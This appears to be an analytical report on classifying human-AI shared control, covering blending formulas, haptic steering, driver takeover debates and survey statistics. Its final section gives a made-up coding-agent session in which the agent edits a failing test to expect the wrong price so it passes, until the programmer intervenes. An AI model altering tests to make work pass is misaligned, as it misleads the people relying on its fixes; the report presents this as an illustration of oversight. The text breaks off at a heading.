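Earlier interviews by Ahmetovic and colleagues suggest that speech is just as important outside the laboratory. All 14 interviewees, who had played with a human copilot or helped others do so, communicated mainly by talking. Regular partners developed a shorthand because full sentences were slow and tiring. One blind player's copilot used calls such as "clear left" and "swoop" to guide him through fights. Another player, who had difficulty speaking, also relied on eye contact.

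The interviewees described copilots with very different amounts of independence, from one that presses only the buttons the player asks for to one that acts alone within rules the two have agreed on. One interviewee worried that a software copilot in charge of shooting would waste all the ammunition, which a rule could prevent. None of the 14 interviewees had used a software copilot, so their views of one were guesses.

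The Influence dimension describes how actors respond to each other's control signals, so it doesn't cover spoken communication between them. A shouted "Jump!" is not a control signal because it never reaches the game. A copilot might look only at the screen and press buttons only when the player asks. All of the copilot's actions would then depend on the player, but not on the player's control signal. A literal reading of the definition would classify the copilot's commands as independent of the player's, which is absurd.

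Cimolino and Graham could reply that they left this out deliberately. Their scheme covers only the sharp end of Flemisch's spear, where the actors control the system together, because in their view researchers already know much more about communication at the blunt end. That limit is reasonable for a survey of steering wheels and surgical tools, where the two ends are usually far apart. They are close together in *Rocket League*, where a player can shout a command and the copilot can carry it out before the ball bounces.

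The experiment can't show that more people preferred the human copilot because he spoke. He also adapted to each participant and played at a more ordinary level, so his actions were easier to follow. To isolate the effect of speech, researchers would need to silence the human in some matches or give the software a voice in others.

The choice of copilot adds further uncertainty. He co-wrote the paper, supervised the sessions and handed out the questionnaires, so some participants may have been reluctant to say that they preferred the bot. But he was a stranger to all of them, whereas the interviewees' copilots were often relatives or friends, and a familiar partner might have done better. He may also have improved as a copilot as the sessions went on. Five minutes is also little time to get used to any partner, particularly one that can't explain itself.

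The scheme could cover speech if its functions took another input, m, for what the human has said. The AI's command would then be a = g(s, h, m), and the human's command could depend on the AI's messages in the same way. An AI agent that works from written instructions may receive almost nothing from the human except m. Messages also have longer-lasting effects than control signals. A push on a trigger affects the other actor only while it continues, but the plan that P5 and the copilot agreed on for the kickoff shaped what both of them did after they had stopped talking.

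## Mediation: how two commands become one

A wheelchair can go only one way at a time, however well or badly its user and its software coordinate. Mediation, the last dimension in Cimolino and Graham's scheme, describes how the human's command and the AI's become the one command that the system executes. It has two categories:

- **Combined:** the system always builds the executed command from both actors' commands.
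- **Selected:** the system executes one actor's command and ignores the other's.

Volvo's lane-keeping assistant, whose push the driver can overpower, is Combined. The assistant by Sentouh and colleagues, which ignores steering it classifies as dangerous, is Selected. The main consequence for users is that a Selected system lets one actor block the other's commands entirely.

Some commands can't be combined. In one system in the survey, a person and an image classifier label the same pictures. If the classifier labels something a car and the person labels it a horse, there is no label halfway between the two.

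A few systems combine the two commands at some times and select one at others. In a clone of the game *Missile Command*, the software aims while the player shoots, which combines their commands. The player can also take over the aiming, and the game then ignores the software's aim. Cimolino and Graham classify this game as Selected, presumably because the definition of Combined includes the word "always".

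### Three ways to combine

The Combined category covers at least three different mechanisms, and they feel quite different to the user when the two actors disagree.

| Mechanism | Example | What happens in a disagreement | What pushing harder does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A wheelchair that averages two velocities | The chair takes a course in between | Nothing, once the joystick is at its limit |
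| Forces on one device | Volvo's steering wheel | The forces partly cancel, and the driver feels it | Gives the driver more of the steering |
| Separate inputs | *Alienated*, in which the player moves and the software shoots | The commands never meet, though the player may dislike the result | Nothing, because the player has no control over the shooting |

Other classifications separate these mechanisms. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) contrasts blending with "parallel" schemes, in which the person might position a robot's hand while the robot controls its grip. De Winter and colleagues distinguish systems that physically connect the human and the automated agent from those that mix their inputs in software.

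The category is too broad, since Cimolino and Graham wanted their terms to reflect what users experience. A driver who can override the automated steering has a very different experience from a player who has no control over firing.

### The weighted sum

Ezeh and colleagues blended velocities in their wheelchair, but the same formula works for forces and positions. Farhadi and colleagues give it in general form:

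executed command = (1 − α) × human's command + α × AI's command

The weight α runs from 0 (full human control) to 1 (full AI control).

Suppose a wheelchair user pushes the joystick straight ahead at 1 meter per second. The software detects a door frame and calls for 0.6 meters per second and a left turn of 20 degrees per second. The chair then does the following:

| α | Speed (meters per second) | Left turn (degrees per second) |
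|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 0.7 | 15 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 20 |

Much of the engineering goes into choosing α, and the simplest option is to fix it. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) describes a robot that gives the operator and the obstacle-avoidance software half the weight each, a value its developers picked by rule of thumb. A fixed weight is easy to predict, but it limits what the software can prevent. If the operator commanded 1 meter per second toward a wall and the software only commanded a stop, the robot would still approach the wall at half a meter per second.

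The formula also makes the two categories harder to separate. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) points out that switching control is a special case of blending, in which all the weight goes to one side. With α at 0.99, a wheelchair user's commands would have almost no effect, yet the chair would still count as Combined.

### When the average hits the pillar

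A well-known flaw of blending is that two safe commands can combine into an unsafe one. Suppose a pillar stands 2 meters in front of the chair, with free space on both sides. The user steers 30 degrees to the left and the planner steers 30 degrees to the right. Either route is safe, but with equal weights the two angles cancel and the chair drives into the pillar.

Slightly unequal weights don't prevent the collision. If the center of the chair has to pass at least half a meter from the center of the pillar, the chair must head about 14.5 degrees to one side. The blended heading is 30 × (1 − 2α) degrees to the left, so every weight between about 0.26 and 0.74 causes a collision. A weight that rises as the chair gets closer may pass through this range just as the chair nears the pillar. The chair crashes only if the disagreement lasts, and a planner that keeps recalculating might switch to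 the user's side once the chair has drifted left.

This has happened in simulation. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) describes a search for situations in which a robot arm controlled by blended commands fails. The search found collisions even when the simulated human was nearly perfect. Either input alone would have avoided a collision, but the two sometimes pointed to opposite sides of the obstacle.

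Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, explains the flaw in terms of probability. A planner could score every possible path. With a pillar ahead, the scores have two peaks, one on each side of the pillar, and a deep valley in the middle. Trautman proves that blending is equivalent to replacing these scores with a single bell curve around the highest-scoring path, which removes the valley, and then compromising between the curve's peak and the user's command. Trautman also notes that blending had become the standard method for assistive wheelchairs.

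His alternative keeps all the peaks. The software scores each path for safety, efficiency and "agreeability", his term for how closely the path matches what the user seems to want, and executes the path with the best overall score. Suppose the planner scores the right path 0.6, the left 0.4 and the middle 0. The user is steering left, so agreeability is 0.9 for the left and 0.1 for the right. Multiplying gives 0.36 for the left and 0.06 for the right. The chair goes left, although the planner on its own would have gone right.

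Trautman also proves that blending generally does worse than his method on the combined measure of agreeability, safety and efficiency. This is limited evidence in its favor, because the method works by maximizing that measure. Whether users prefer his method depends on how well the software models what they want, which a proof can't establish.

In a wheelchair of this kind, the planner chooses one command, using the joystick as evidence of what the user wants, and the chair executes it. Cimolino and Graham label such a chair Combined, although it doesn't merge two commands. "Selected" doesn't fit either, because the chosen command may be one that neither actor would have given alone.

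*Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) classifies systems as "indirect blending" when the executed command is the solution to an optimization problem. One example is software that alters the human's command only when a collision would otherwise be inevitable.

### Setting the weight by confidence

Designers who keep the formula can still choose the weight more carefully. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) proposed basing it on the robot's confidence about the user's goal. When a person starts steering a robot arm toward a table with a cup and a bowl on it, the two goals are equally likely, so α should be near 0. As the arm moves toward the cup, the software might reach 90 percent confidence in that goal and take over most of the movement. Their later paper, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), concluded from a user study that the weight should also depend on the robot's confidence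 in itself and on the particular user.

Mediation can be dangerous when the software is confident but wrong. In *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), monkeys steered a robot through brain implants, and an obstacle appeared partway through the movement. If the decoded command would have caused a collision, the software took full control for 150 milliseconds. In one failed trial, the monkey tried to correct the robot's course after it had passed the obstacle, but the software was by then confident that the monkey wanted a different target and overrode the correction.

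*Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice, 2021) addresses the pillar problem more directly. The software learns to recognize decision points, where there are several ways around an obstacle or several possible goals, and gives the human more authority there. In front of the pillar, the user would pick a side and the software would then help. This division of labor is sensible if the user can steer well enough to make the choice clear, which may be hard with a sip-and-puff switch.

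### A weight for each direction

A single α also causes trouble when a person agrees with the robot about some parts of a movement but not others. *Dimension-Specific Shared Autonomy for Handling Disagreement in Telemanipulation* (Bowman and Zhang, 2023) studies people controlling a robot hand remotely. The hand can move along three axes and rotate about each of them. A conventional controller gives the robot more weight as the hand approaches its goal. The version Bowman and Zhang used for comparison sets α to about 0.16 at the start, 0.48 halfway and 0.89 when a tenth of the distance remains.

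If the operator has almost reached a mug and wants to turn the hand to grasp it from the side, the robot has 89 percent of the control over the rotation as well. The operator turns harder to compensate, and the operator and robot work against each other over the last few centimeters.

Bowman and Zhang's controller calculates a separate weight for each of the six movements. It works out how much help the standard rule would give at the robot's current position, and how much it would give at the position of the operator's own hand. It then chooses a weight between the two, depending on how willing the operator seems to be to accept help:

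weight = operator's value + willingness × (robot's value − operator's value)

If the robot's value is 0.9, the operator's is 0.3 and willingness is 0.25, the weight is 0.45. The software estimates willingness by comparing the operator's speed in that direction with the operator's earlier attempts and the robot's plan.

Ten volunteers used both controllers to move kitchen utensils from a holder to a bin, with 90 runs for each controller. The researchers added a time delay and errors in the robot's estimate of the goal. People finished significantly faster with separate weights, and the robot's movements matched theirs more closely. The success rate was also higher, but not significantly. The closer match is partly by design, since the controller with separate weights follows the operator more. The faster times are better evidence, because a robot with less authority might be expected to be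 slower.

Separate weights wouldn't prevent the collision with the pillar. Left and right are on the same axis, so the controller would still average them.

### Pushing on the same wheel

In haptic shared control, the human and the automation push on the same physical device, and each can sense the other's force. *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms* (Izadi and Ghasemi, 2020) models a steering wheel that the driver's hands, a motor and the road all turn at once. The driver's arms act roughly like a spring that pulls the wheel toward the angle the driver wants. The motor acts like a second spring, pulling the wheel toward the software's target angle.

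Ignoring the road, the wheel settles where the two pulls balance:

wheel angle = (driver's stiffness × driver's angle + motor's stiffness × motor's angle) ÷ total stiffness

This is a weighted average again, with α equal to the motor's share of the total stiffness. If the driver's command is 20 degrees left, the motor's command is 20 degrees right and both are equally stiff, the wheel stays straight and the car hits the obstacle that either command would have avoided. But the driver can feel the disagreement and tense their arms. If this makes them three times as stiff as the motor, α falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the wheel turns 10 degrees to the left.

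Haptic shared control therefore still averages the two commands, but it lets the driver change the weight immediately, without waiting for software to infer what they want. The drawback is that authority depends on strength. A stiff enough motor would overpower anyone, and many wheelchair users need assistance because they can't push harder.

The automation can adjust its stiffness too. Izadi and Ghasemi's controller is designed to keep the wheel close to the angles that the driver and the automation each intend, while reducing the force between them. In simulations of avoiding an obstacle, it lowered the automation's stiffness when the aim was to hand authority to the driver, which reduced the disagreement, and raised it when the driver's steering was insufficient. The simulations used a mathematical model of the driver, so they show that the controller works as designed but not how a startled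 person would respond.

### Dividing the job by phase

Some recent designs avoid merging commands by giving the person and the software different parts of the job. In *One Body, Two Minds*, Koczy, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a robotic hand worn on the forearm. The person moves the hand close to a tool, and the software closes the fingers around it. A spoken message announces the grasp. The person then nods to operate the tool, such as a drill, or shakes their head to release it. They can also make the hand let go at any time.

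Forty-four people used the system for five two-handed tasks, including scooping ice cream and lighting candles. Their average time for the full set fell from 306 seconds on the first attempt to 235 on the third, and the most reliable version of the software completed 93.6 percent of tasks. Koczy and colleagues argue that clear phases are easier to understand than continuous blending. The experiment doesn't test this, because nobody used a blended version. The faster times aren't evidence for it either, since people would probably have got faster at unfamiliar tasks with any controller.

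*Brain-controlled assistive robots work best when they share the workload with users* (Setionago 2026) describes an experiment by researchers at Araya, a company in Tokyo, that compared shared control with full automation. Thirty healthy adults directed robots in a virtual kitchen with brain signals, muscle signals and eye movements. Under shared control, people chose what the robot should do and looked at where it should go, and the robot drove there by itself. This succeeded 80 percent of the time, compared with 66.7 percent for full automation, in which people chose only the final goal. Full automation was faster and took less effort, but people felt less in control. Shared control was more reliable partly because accurate eye tracking made up for noisy brain signals, so its advantage might shrink if the brain signals improved.

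### Should drivers share or trade?

Driving has produced the sharpest disagreement about these choices. Abbink and Joost de Winter, who co-wrote *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, debated the subject for about ten years in front of their students at Delft University of Technology. Abbink argued for haptic shared control and de Winter for traded control.

Abbink argues that as long as drivers are legally responsible for catching the automation's failures, they should share control with it so that they can correct it without switching it off. Trading control works for airline pilots because they have extensive training, strict procedures and usually plenty of time, all of which drivers lack. Carmakers could use the same software for either approach, since it can push on the wheel or take it over.

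His most striking evidence is a 2008 simulator experiment by Flemisch and colleagues, in which a sensor failed without warning just before a curve. The drivers who were sharing control stayed in their lane, while all those who had handed over the driving went off the road.

De Winter replies that such failures are rare and that keeping a human in the loop also allows human error. He cites a simulator study by Bhardwaj and colleagues in which drivers had to steer around a pedestrian. He uses its results to calculate the expected collisions in 1,000 emergencies if the automation steers correctly in 99 percent of them and into oncoming traffic in the rest. He expects 10 collisions when the car takes over completely, 55 with strong haptic guidance and 228 with weak guidance. He adds that full takeover would cause fewer collisions than sharing even if the automation were right only 75 percent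 of the time.

These large differences don't show that drivers are good at trading control, because the steering wheel was disconnected in the takeover condition. Drivers couldn't spoil a good maneuver or rescue a bad one. The 10 collisions are just the 1 percent of cases in which the automation fails. The study supports locking the driver out for a few seconds when the software is very reliable. It provides little evidence about asking a driver to supervise for an hour and then take over, which is the situation that worries Abbink.

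De Winter is more persuasive in arguing that haptic guidance adds little to ordinary driving. In one experiment on a narrow road, guidance reduced the average distance from the center of the lane from 8.7 to 7.4 centimeters, while drivers sped up from about 106 to 113 kilometers per hour. Guidance can also irritate drivers, who have to steer against it if they want to change lanes while the software is keeping the car in its lane.

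The third author, Bastiaan Petermeijer, thinks the answer depends on how complex the surroundings are, because that determines how much warning a car can give. On a highway, where the car can ask for help 10 seconds ahead, trading is reasonable. In a city, trouble can appear within a second or two, and a driver who is already steering can react faster. In a test-track study of a car that passed too close to a parked vehicle, Petermeijer and colleagues found that drivers preferred sharing, even though they had to push against the wheel.

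Petermeijer is probably right, though he concedes that his account is a hypothesis and that little evidence shows physically engaged drivers also stay mentally engaged. The stop-signal experiment by Bissett and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that they do. Petermeijer also expected trading to suit a wider range of conditions as automation improved. Driverless taxis now operate in city traffic, but they don't settle the debate, because nobody inside them has to take over.

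### Propose, evaluate, execute

Combined and Selected both assume that the system receives two commands and has to reconcile them. Another common arrangement starts with only one command. One actor proposes an action and the other evaluates it before anything happens, as when a person answers an AI agent's approval prompts.

The term "selected" comes close to describing the case where a human approves or rejects the AI's command. If the human says yes, the system executes that command, and if not, the human gives another. The term doesn't fit exactly because "yes" is a judgment about the AI's command rather than a command to the wheelchair or the car. How good that judgment is depends on whether the person was paying attention.

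Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026), in *From Proposal to Execution*, published a mathematical model of this arrangement in October 2026. It works as follows:

1. The robot and the human each make a move in the interaction. For example, the robot suggests crossing a bridge and the human considers the suggestion.
2. The model looks up the context, which consists of the current level of autonomy and the human's attention. Attention means how much capacity the human has to evaluate the proposal and respond.
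3. From the moves and the context, a rule determines which kind of interaction is taking place.
4. That kind of interaction determines how the proposal is resolved, and so which action someone actually carries out.
5. The action changes the world, and possibly the context, and the cycle begins again.

Shekhar and colleagues describe five kinds of interaction. In teleoperation the human acts, and in full autonomy the robot does. Recovery is a fallback for when the interaction breaks down, for instance because the human isn't paying enough attention.

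The other two, advice and authorization, differ in who carries out an accepted proposal. With advice, the human does it. With authorization, the robot does. If the human refuses, the human chooses and carries out an action in both cases. This matters whenever one of them is better at the task, as their example of three bridges shows:

| Bridge | Immediate result for the human | Immediate result for the robot | Later reward |
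|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 10, with probability 0.8 |
| 2 | −15 | −40 | 150, with probability 0.99 |
| 3 | −15 | 20 | 112, with probability 0.9 |

The human counts later rewards at only 20 percent of their value, while the robot counts them at 99 percent. Left alone, the human takes bridge 1, which is worth 15 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 10 = 16.6, and the robot takes bridge 3, which is worth about 120. The best result is for the human to cross bridge 2, which is worth about 132 by the robot's weighting. The human wouldn't choose this bridge, and the robot would lose too much reward by crossing it, so they can reach this result only if the robot advises it and the human agrees.

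The value of advice therefore depends on the probability that the human accepts it:

value = probability of acceptance × 132 + probability of refusal × 16.6

If the human is attentive and accepts advice 95 percent of the time, advising is worth about 126, more than either the human or the robot could achieve alone. If the human is inattentive and accepts only 20 percent of the time, advising is worth about 40. The robot should advise only if the probability of acceptance is above roughly 0.90, and otherwise cross bridge 3 alone. This calculation uses the robot's foresight to value an accepted proposal and the human's to value a refused one, so the comparison is questionable. Using the robot's foresight for both lowers the threshold only slightly, to about 0.89.

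By the same arithmetic, authorization has no benefit in this example. The robot's best proposal would be bridge 3, worth 120 if the human approved and 16.6 if not, so asking could only reduce the expected value. But the example assumes that the robot already knows the rewards, and in practice people require authorization mainly because the robot might be mistaken.

Shekhar and colleagues also ran the model on a simulated grid with three bridges and five levels of attention. Just above the first bridge, the probability that the human accepted the advice to cross rose from 0.56 at very low attention to 0.92 at high attention. Near the second bridge, the robot did better to suggest moving left when attention was low and crossing the bridge when attention was high.

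The study had no human participants, and its model assumes that the robot can observe how attentive the human is and that inattentive humans reject good advice more often. Real people who have stopped paying attention may instead approve everything, in which case a high acceptance rate would be a warning sign. The model could represent this with a different acceptance rule, and its main purpose is to make that rule easy to find and change. As Shekhar and colleagues acknowledge, a standard decision model could express the same behavior, but it might hide the human's judgment among the probabilities of what happens next.

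## What the 55 classified systems show

Cimolino and Graham's table categorizes each of their 55 systems on all four dimensions but doesn't total the columns. This report's totals and the cross-tabulations further down come from counting the entries in that table, so they are worth checking against the original before use.

| Dimension | Number of systems in each category |
|---|---|
| AI role | 34 Supportive, 10 Complementary, 6 Delegated, 4 Cooptable, 1 Reciprocal |
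| Supervision | 23 By AI, 17 Unsupervised, 9 By Human, 6 Mutual |
| Influence | 19 Independent, 13 Interpreted, 13 Guided, 10 Codependent |
| Mediation | 42 Combined, 13 Selected |

The most common categories are Supportive, By AI, Independent and Combined. Only two of the 55 systems, a robot arm for people with motor disabilities and a wheelchair, have all four labels, and the wheelchair's Influence label is probably wrong. So the survey contains no typical system.

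The systems fill 28 of the 160 possible combinations, and 19 of those 28 contain a single system. The two fullest combinations contain six systems each. In one, the software has its own task and neither actor monitors or responds to the other, as in *Alienated* and the Origin router. The other contains *Gekku Aim*, a lane-keeping assistant, two wheelchairs, a drone and a rescue robot. Engineers in four fields arrived at this same arrangement, which supports Cimolino and Graham's premise that these fields have been solving the same problems separately.

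Two systems can have identical labels and still differ in how quickly a supervisor has to act and how much harm a mistake would do, because none of the four dimensions covers either. Tesla's Navigate on Autopilot, for example, has the same four labels as Tanagra, a tool that fills in missing terrain after a designer changes part of a video game level. In both cases a person hands over a task, checks the software's work and takes back control if the work is bad. But a driver has to notice a mistake much sooner than a level designer, who can take all afternoon to spot a misplaced platform.

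### Four patterns that cross fields

Cimolino and Graham used Subspaces Explorer, software by Erasmo Artur and Rosane Minghim, to find groups of similar systems. It draws a version of a RadViz chart, which arranges attributes around a circle and places each item closer to the attributes it has, so systems with similar attributes form clusters. Cimolino and Graham selected the clusters whose members were most alike and merged them into four patterns.

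| Pattern | Labels that define it | Systems with those labels | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilant savior | Supportive, By AI, Interpreted, Selected | 6 | A drone that overrides the pilot if it predicts that a command would be unsafe |
| Supportive patron | Supportive, By AI, Combined | 13 | Haptic Intelligentsia, a hot glue gun that pushes the user's hand back toward a hidden shape |
| Compromise negotiator | Codependent, Combined | 10 | A car by Johns and colleagues in which driver and software both turn the wheel and feel each other's force |
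| Equal partner | Complementary | 10 | A walking aid that brakes to catch its user in a fall |

In the first two patterns the software supervises the person, but it intervenes differently in each. The drone replaces the pilot's command, while the glue gun only adds a push. The glue gun's user can't see the shape the software is working from and finds its surface by feeling the resistance.

Identifying these patterns took judgment as well as the chart. Artur and Minghim (2019), in *A novel visual approach for enhanced attribute analysis and selection*, call the user essential to this kind of analysis because automated techniques can't yet build in what the user knows. Cimolino and Graham also wanted patterns of similar size, with 7 to 16 systems each, and they left out a cluster of miscellaneous systems at the center of the chart. Only six systems fit their written definition of the vigilant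 savior. One more wheelchair differs from those six only in its Influence label, so they may have applied the definition a little more loosely than they wrote it.

Three systems fit two patterns. The digital airbrush, for instance, is both a compromise negotiator and an equal partner. Nineteen systems fit none. Four of those nineteen have identical labels, though they come from three fields: a lane-keeping assistant, two devices that move a musician's muscles, and the surgical tool that amplifies forces. Someone willing to accept smaller groups could have made these four a fifth pattern.

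The more serious omission is human supervision. Seven of the nine systems in which a person supervises the AI, including Navigate on Autopilot, fit none of the four patterns. The patterns are still a useful summary of software that helps or corrects people.

### Are the dimensions independent?

Cimolino and Graham's claim that the dimensions are orthogonal, or logically independent, is about what someone could build, so the categories can still be related among the systems people have built. Similarly, a car's color doesn't restrict its size, even if most of the vans in a town are white.

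In the sample, Supervision and Influence are clearly related:

| | Independent | Interpreted | Guided | Codependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By AI | 5 | 11 | 5 | 2 |
| Unsupervised | 8 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| By Human | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Mutual | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The AI supervises the human in 11 of the 13 Interpreted systems. If the two labels were unrelated, we would expect about 5.4 (13 × 23 ÷ 55), and randomly shuffling the labels would produce 11 or more about once in 2,000 tries. That overstates the evidence, because six of the 11 are mobility aids that do much the same job. Without the survey's nine mobility aids, the AI supervises the human in five of the seven remaining Interpreted systems, which would happen by chance about once in 50 tries.

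This connection exists because software that corrects a person's commands usually has to read them first. But software can also read commands without looking for mistakes, as Engel and colleagues' drone software does.

The empty cell in the table is weaker evidence of a pattern. Nine systems are By Human and 13 are Interpreted, so about two should be both if the two categories were unrelated, and chance would produce no overlap about 7 percent of the time. Similarly, no Codependent system is Selected, although about 2.4 would be expected, and chance would produce that result about 5 percent of the time. Searching a set of cross-tabulations for zeros will turn up a few by chance.

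Both missing pairs are also easy to imagine. An Interpreted and By Human system could be a robot arm that predicts from the first movement of a joystick which cup the user wants and reaches for it, while the user watches and takes over if the prediction is wrong. A Codependent and Selected system could be an arm that shows its planned movement on a screen and revises the plan as the user steers, with a switch that passes on only one of the two commands.

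The definitions themselves raise more doubt about orthogonality. Cimolino and Graham see no reason why a role would constrain the other three choices. Yet when they explain games such as *Alienated*, they derive the other labels from the role. They write that the player and the software perform different tasks and "therefore" don't supervise or influence each other, and that their inputs don't conflict and "are therefore Combined".

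The first of these inferences is only a tendency. Eight of the ten Complementary systems are Unsupervised and seven are Independent, but the airbrush is neither. The second is close to a rule, since all ten Complementary systems are Combined. If the human never performs the software's task, there is only one command for that task and no other to select. A Complementary system could be Selected only if it also had a task that both actors performed, as the airbrush does with its trigger.

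Supervision and Influence overlap in a similar way. If every response by a supervisor counted as influence, a By Human system would have to be Guided or Codependent, a By AI system Interpreted or Codependent, and a Mutual system Codependent. Only nine of the 16 pairings in the table would remain possible, and the 160 combinations would shrink to 90.

Of the 38 systems with some form of supervision, 18 would break these rules. The labels for those 18 make sense only if a supervisor can monitor the system rather than the other actor's commands. Cimolino and Graham give the example of a Tesla driver who doesn't know exactly what the software is doing but knows they don't like it. The driver is reacting to where the car is going. So orthogonality, too, depends on limiting Influence to direct responses to the other actor's commands.

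### One position per system

Cimolino and Graham report that every system occupies a single position in the scheme. The *Missile Command* clone sometimes combines commands and sometimes selects one. It has a single Mediation label only because any system that ever ignores one actor's command counts as Selected.

By that rule, the Mavic Air 2 should be Selected too, because when it loses the pilot's signal it flies home with no human command to combine. Cimolino and Graham list it as Combined, perhaps because they were thinking of ordinary flight. But then the Combined label describes only one of the drone's modes, even though its Reciprocal role describes all of them together.

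This is harder to avoid with newer machines. The robotic forearm hand that Koczy and colleagues built changes how it shares control with the wearer during every task. They describe "mutual autonomy" while the wearer and the hand search for an object and grasp it, then mainly human control while the tool is running. A single set of labels could not describe both phases accurately.

The simplest remedy is to classify modes or phases instead of whole machines. The drone would then get one position for manual flight, another for following its pilot and a third for flying home, and a designer could see how many different relationships the pilot has to keep track of. The description would be longer, and somebody would have to decide where one phase ends and the next begins.

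*Shared Control/Autonomy* (Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement and sorts 195 robotics papers by technical approach, using labels such as "input blending", "traded control" and "supervisory control". The counts add up to 325, so many papers must have more than one label. This avoids forcing a choice, but the categories don't place a system at one point on a chart.

### Would two people choose the same labels?

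At least two of the Influence labels conflict with Cimolino and Graham's own descriptions of the systems. The wheelchair that models what its user wants and Dragan and Srinivasa's robot arm, which predicts the object that the user is trying to grab, are both listed as Independent but should be Interpreted.

The engineers' accounts also support this. In the wheelchair that Ezeh and colleagues built, the planner's goal changes with the user's command, because the goal is a spot 1 meter away in the commanded direction. The sip-and-puff switch can indicate only eight directions, so when the user signals a turn with it, the software treats a range of directions around the one signaled as acceptable to the user.

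The blended wheelchair in the same experiment also uses this planner, so both chairs are probably Interpreted, and only one label is wrong rather than the two being swapped.

The robot arm is simpler to classify. Dragan and Srinivasa write in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* that the robot tries to predict the user's intent and help accomplish it. The prediction falls under Influence. The extended abstract *Assistive Teleoperation* describes how the robot then combines that prediction with the user's input, which falls under Mediation.

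A third discrepancy may be only a typing error. In their text, Cimolino and Graham include one drone among the remote-controlled robots whose software uses the human's commands, but in their table they classify it as Independent. They say the robots on this list are fewer than half of those surveyed, but the list has five of the nine, so the drone may not belong there. A human supervises the drone, so if the text is right and the drone is Interpreted, it fills the one empty cell in the cross-tabulation of Supervision and Influence.

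Correcting the first two labels would raise the number of Interpreted systems from 13 to 15, and the AI would supervise in 12 of the 15. The number of filled combinations would stay at 28, even if the drone's label were corrected too. The broad results therefore hold, but a claim about a single empty cell can depend on one letter or digit in a list.

Errors of this kind are hard to rule out because Cimolino and Graham report no agreement between independent raters. The usual check would be for two people to classify the same systems separately, working from the same descriptions, and then compare their labels. They would also need to allow for lucky agreement. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, does this as follows:

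kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The correction for chance agreement matters most for Mediation, where 42 of the 55 systems have the same label. Two people who assigned Combined and Selected at random in those proportions would agree about 64 percent of the time, compared with about 26 percent for Influence. Agreement of 85 percent would therefore give a kappa of about 0.58 for Mediation but 0.80 for Influence.

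Small disagreements also add up across dimensions. If two raters agreed on each of the four dimensions 90 percent of the time, and their disagreements were unrelated, they would agree on all four labels for a system only about 66 percent of the time. That might be good enough for conversations between designers, the scheme's main purpose, but it would be a poor basis for counting which combinations exist.

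### What an empty combination means

The surveyed systems fill 28 of the 160 combinations and leave 132 empty, mostly because there are only 55 systems, which must leave at least 105 combinations empty. If every combination were equally likely, some systems would share one by chance, and about 47 combinations would be filled.

Some categories are also far more common than others. If each category kept its actual share of the systems but the four dimensions were unrelated, the 55 systems would fill about 35 positions. They actually fill 28. Only the drop from 35 to 28 reflects particular categories occurring together, and part of that drop may be chance.

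An individual gap can still mean several things. Some combinations are empty because they would make little sense, such as a system with completely separate tasks that selects between two commands. Others may be bad designs that engineers rejected without publishing anything about them, or designs that nobody thought of, and readers can't tell from the table which they are.

The classification also can't show that the filled combinations are good designs, because engineers often publish a new arrangement before anyone knows whether people can use it well. Hagenow and colleagues found that 41 of the 195 papers they reviewed had fewer than two participants, which usually meant no formal user evaluation. Among studies with more than two participants, the median was 10.

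The way Cimolino and Graham searched is the most likely explanation for many of the gaps. They looked for systems that were novel in some way, so they had little reason to collect several similar drones. The Reciprocal role, in which people can both hand over tasks and take over the software's tasks, accounts for 32 of the 160 combinations. The survey has only one Reciprocal system, so 31 of those combinations are empty. These gaps are not enough to conclude that designers have neglected such systems.

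Hagenow and colleagues' review suggests how much a sample of 55 can miss. They searched only three robotics publications, for 2020 to 2024, and kept 195 of the 405 candidate papers they found. Twenty-two of the 195 involved inferring the user's intentions or goals, and 14 involved supervisory control. Their counts don't show how many papers did both, but classifying the papers with Cimolino and Graham's four questions would be a direct way to look for the missing pair of Interpreted and By Human. It wouldn't establish whether the pair occurs in games or cars, which general robotics publications cover little, if at all.

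Some gaps do point to designs worth trying, and Cimolino and Graham propose three:

- a car for disabled drivers, based on the equal partner pattern, in which the software also interprets the driver's commands
- a system for the performing arts in which the performer can take over the AI's tasks, much as the driver of the horse-like car can
- a remotely operated robot arm that guides its user, so that the user can understand the help it is giving

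They caution that technical problems or human limitations might rule these designs out. The first differs most from the 55 systems, none of which is both Complementary and Interpreted. For example, a driver might control the speed while the software did all the steering and treated slowing down before a junction as a sign that the driver wanted to turn. The driver would have no direct way to correct a wrong guess about the turn, so the design would also need some form of human supervision.

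The other two proposals each apply an existing arrangement in a new field. None of the nine remotely operated robots in the survey is Guided, but 13 systems in other fields are, including surgical tools and sketching aids. A gap like this is more promising than an empty position in the full set of 160, because a designer can adapt working examples.

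## Where the four dimensions fit and fail for AI agents

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. It can read and edit a user's files and run any command the user could run. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists the steps the agent might take after someone types "fix the failing tests". Tests are short programs that check whether a larger program gives the right results. The session below follows those steps and uses the product's actual controls, but the shop and the mistake are made up.

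1. An online shop has stopped applying its 10 percent discount, and one of its tests is failing. The programmer types "fix the failing tests".
2. The agent asks to run the tests, and the programmer approves. The output shows that an order should cost $90 but costs $100.
3. The agent searches for the relevant files and reads them.
4. The agent edits the test so that it expects $100. The programmer notices, presses Escape to stop the agent, and types "Put the test back. It was right, and the discount function is wrong."
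5. The agent restores the test and repairs the function.
6. The agent asks to run the tests again. The programmer approves, and they pass.

The programmer has chosen "accept edits", a mode in which the agent changes files without asking but needs permission for most commands.

### Is this shared control?

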